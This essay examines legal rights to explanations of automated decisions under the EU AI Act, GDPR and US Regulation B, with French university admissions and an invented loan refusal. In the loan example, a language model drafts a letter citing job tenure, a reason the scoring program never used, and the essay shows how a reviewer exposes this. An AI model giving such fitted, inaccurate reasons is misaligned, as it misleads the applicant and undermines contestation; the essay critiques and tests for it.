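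In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains in its recitals that technical standards and national supervision were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out the amended timetable, under which Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to systems like the one that scored Nadia. Article 86 belongs to Chapter IX, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

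However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Nadia's system as high-risk, Article 6(2), is in the postponed part. The agency could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. Nadia could reply that the legislators chose which chapters to postpone and left out the one containing Article 86. Her reading follows the timetable more closely, but a court might accept the agency's.

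### The American rule for lenders

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, rules out vague reasons, such as that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal factor even if its connection with creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant, but need not explain how or why it counted against her.

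That is only a duty to explain. A lender could meet it by truthfully telling an applicant that her score was lower because of where she shops. She would learn what the lender had relied on, which might help her show discrimination, but the lender would not have to justify its choice of factor to her.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, wrote in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific reasons, as other lenders must. In 2023 it added that lenders cannot tick the closest reason on its sample form if the real one is not listed. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and proposed in November 2025 to narrow other parts of Regulation B. Neither step removed the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation, not from guidance.

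### Whether an explanation must include a justification

Tajouri and colleagues point out that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines "explanation" or explicitly requires a justification. Górski argues that courts should nevertheless read the right to an explanation as including a legal justification.

Górski argues against several narrower readings of the GDPR. Some scholars found only a limited right to information in it, a view that the Court of Justice has now rejected. An appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only how much each factor weighs across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. But income might carry half the weight in a model overall even when credit history decided the case at hand. The advocate general who advised the Court of Justice on SCHUFA wanted both the overall weights and the reasons for the individual result.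 Górski considers all of these approaches too technical. He wants the bank to set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

He compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who consults an expert witness. A Polish court is not bound by an expert's opinion and cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. A bank should likewise take responsibility for a refusal instead of pointing to the score. The comparison works well for responsibility, but it doesn't settle how much the bank must say.

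Part of Górski's evidence comes from experiments in which lawyers saw texts with highlights on the passages that had most influenced a classifier. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlights. This shows that the explanations came in the wrong form for them, but not that they needed a justification, since a plain counterfactual might have served them well. Much of what Górski calls actionable knowledge, such as which credit card to cancel, is also explanation rather than justification. His reading of Article 18(8) is debatable too. He stresses that it covers "significance" and "effects" as well as "logic", but those words most naturally refer to what the processing did to the decision, not to whether the decision was right.

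The right to contest a decision better supports his conclusion. An applicant who knows only that her postcode lowered her score can complain, but she cannot argue her case until the bank gives a reason for counting postcodes. Under European guidelines on the GDPR, organisations should already explain why they consider each category of data pertinent. Górski reports that Berlin's data protection authority has required a justification for an automated decision.

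His proposal becomes risky where he describes the justification as external and persuasive, and would leave out the model's exact workings. He suggests that a language model could write the text from the facts of the case and the output of explanation tools, with rules from human experts to guard against errors. Such a system could easily justify a loan decision with grounds that played no part in it, like the shadow in the left lung. The Court's phrase "actually applied" rules out such grounds. A bank can add a justification to its explanation, but the GDPR does not allow it to give the justification instead.

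### What French universities tell rejected applicants

Tajouri and colleagues examined how French universities explain refusals, relying largely on *Contester Parcoursup*, a 2024 book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie. School leavers apply through Parcoursup, a national platform that matches applicants with places. A similar platform, Monmaster, handles master's programmes. Departments assess candidates by their own criteria, some by hand and others with local algorithms.

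Rejected applicants file about 23,000 formal appeals a year. Many also write to the department, and a single department can receive 500 to 1,000 such requests. It usually answers with a standard text, sometimes prepared in advance by legal and academic staff or generated by software.

A university refused a student a place on its master's in notarial law. She had a respectable record and had completed internships in the profession, which she felt nobody had taken into account. In such cases Monmaster records a "satisfactory level" as the reason for refusal, while those admitted have an "excellent level". According to the director of one master's programme in law, grades decide admission in practice, although regulations forbid selecting master's students on that basis.

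The phrase "satisfactory level" barely explains the refusal, because the student learns little from it about how her level was measured. It does not justify the refusal either, since a satisfactory level sounds like a ground for admission. If the director is right, a full explanation would mention grades and would show that the department had broken the rules. An organisation in that position has a motive to stay vague, which is one reason applicants should not have to accept a justification in place of an explanation.

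The other answers applicants receive are accurate but do not address their concerns. Technical support explains how the matching algorithm works, but a refused applicant wants to know why the programme preferred others, or where else she should apply. The platform's designers reply that the system complies with the law, but applicants appeal to a different norm, that a good student deserves the course of her choice. A programme with 100 places and 300 excellent applicants has to refuse 200 people who did nothing wrong, so it can only justify how it chooses among the 300. Parcoursup's predecessor often drew lots in oversubscribed subjects, a practice with no basis in law.

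Tajouri and colleagues conclude that the attempts at justification mostly fail, and they recommend a real dialogue between universities and applicants. Their evidence for the failure is uneven. Their sources mostly record the anger of people who had just lost a place and who might have rejected good reasons too. In a 2019 survey they cite, a large minority of students (27%) called the platform unfair. They did not test whether other letters or conversations would have persuaded more people. Dialogue would also take a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, 1,000 requests would take one member of staff about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

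Publishing the standards would take less work. Kolářová and Schmude propose that organisations state the norms behind their systems. A law department might announce that it ranks applicants by their marks in certain subjects and gives internships no weight, and explain why. The future notary would then know before applying that her internships would not help, and could object that regulations forbid ranking by grades. Somebody would still have to compare the announcement with the actual rankings to check that the department follows its stated norms.

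### Three letters about one refusal

In an invented example, Ruth applies to a bank for a loan that would cost her €300 a month. Her income is €2,000 and she already pays €580 a month on other loans, so her debt payments would rise to €880, or 44% of her income. She has also missed two payments in the past year. The bank's program adds 0.01 to her score for each percentage point of income that goes on debt and 0.15 for each missed payment:

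44 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.74

The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.60. Its first draft of a letter to Ruth contains a list of attribution scores, which compare her with the average applicant:

> Average score: 0.28
> Missed payments: +0.27
> Share of income spent on debt: +0.19
> Your score: 0.74

A language model writes the second draft. It has Ruth's file, which shows that she changed jobs eight months ago, and it has the outcome, but not the formula:

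> Thank you for your application. You started your current job only eight months ago, and for a loan of this size we look for a longer record of stable income. We would be glad to hear from you again once you have been there for two years.

An employee writes the third:

> We have refused your application. Our scoring program made this decision, and no employee has reviewed it yet. The program counted two things against you. You missed payments on your car loan in March and June, according to our records, and with the new loan, your debt payments would take up €880 of your monthly income of €2,000. Our policy is to refuse loans that applicants are likely to struggle to repay. We count missed payments and existing debts because past customers with more of either have defaulted more often. We would have approved the loan if you had missed only one payment, or if your debt payments had come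 to no more than €600 a month. Paying off your car loan, which costs you €320 a month, would be enough. Otherwise, the missed March payment will stop counting after twelve months, and we would then approve the same application if nothing else had changed. If our records are wrong, or if we should consider something else about your situation, you can write to the lending team within 30 days. An employee with authority to reverse the decision will review it and send you reasons. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

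The list is a faithful explanation, but it leaves out the threshold, so Ruth cannot tell how far she was from approval. It also gives her no reason to think the bank should count these factors. If the two factors were stated in ordinary words, they would probably satisfy the American rule, since "excessive obligations in relation to income" and missed payments are standard reasons on the bureau's sample form. They are a poor match for the European right to an intelligible explanation that she can use to contest the decision.

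The second letter is a rationalisation. Ruth did change jobs, and a cautious lender might reasonably care about that, but the program does not use that information, so the letter fails the American rule as well as the European ones. The third letter contains an explanation, a justification, and instructions for Ruth if she disagrees with either. A bank that regards its weights as a trade secret could still send this letter, because the letter describes the changes that would lead to approval without giving the formula.

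### How a reviewer can tell the letters apart

To check the letters, a reviewer needs the scoring program and the provenance record of Ruth's application. The reviewer can then change one stated factor at a time and run the program again. Reading the letters is not enough, because everything in the second letter about Ruth is true and it may well be the most pleasant to receive.

| Change to Ruth's record | Score | Decision |
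|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | Refuse |
| Ten years in her job | 0.74 | Refuse |
| One missed payment instead of two | 0.59 | Approve |
| Car loan paid off | 0.58 | Approve |

The second row exposes the rationalisation, which Ruth would not discover by waiting to see whether the letter's advice works. By the time she has been in her job for two years, both missed payments will have stopped counting, and the bank will approve her if her debts are the same. She would probably conclude that the letter had been right, but she would have waited 16 months for a loan that she might have had at once if one of the missed payments was a mistake in the bank's records.

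The reviewer can also test the employee or language model that writes the letters. She gives the model Ruth's file again, but this time tells it that the bank approved the loan. If it writes just as confidently that a new job shows ambition and rising income, it is fitting its reasons to the outcome it was given, and they are no evidence of how the program reached its decision. An employee who knows the formula would notice that the approval does not match the score.

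To check for omissions, the reviewer instead keeps the stated factors fixed and varies everything else in the record, such as age, address and occupation, using combinations that occur among real applicants. If the decision changes, the letter has left something out. With a formula this short, she can see that nothing is missing, but with a black box she would need many runs and could still miss a rare combination.

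These tests cover only the explanation. To assess the justification, the reviewer has to find the lending policy and check that the bank adopted it before it refused Ruth. The Supreme Court refused to let the Commission defend its order on new grounds in *Chenery* for much the same reason. The reviewer should also check past loans to see whether customers with missed payments defaulted more often, and ask whether the threshold of 0.60 is reasonable, which she cannot settle from the data alone. To test the promised review, she can send the lending team some cases with known errors and count how many it corrects.
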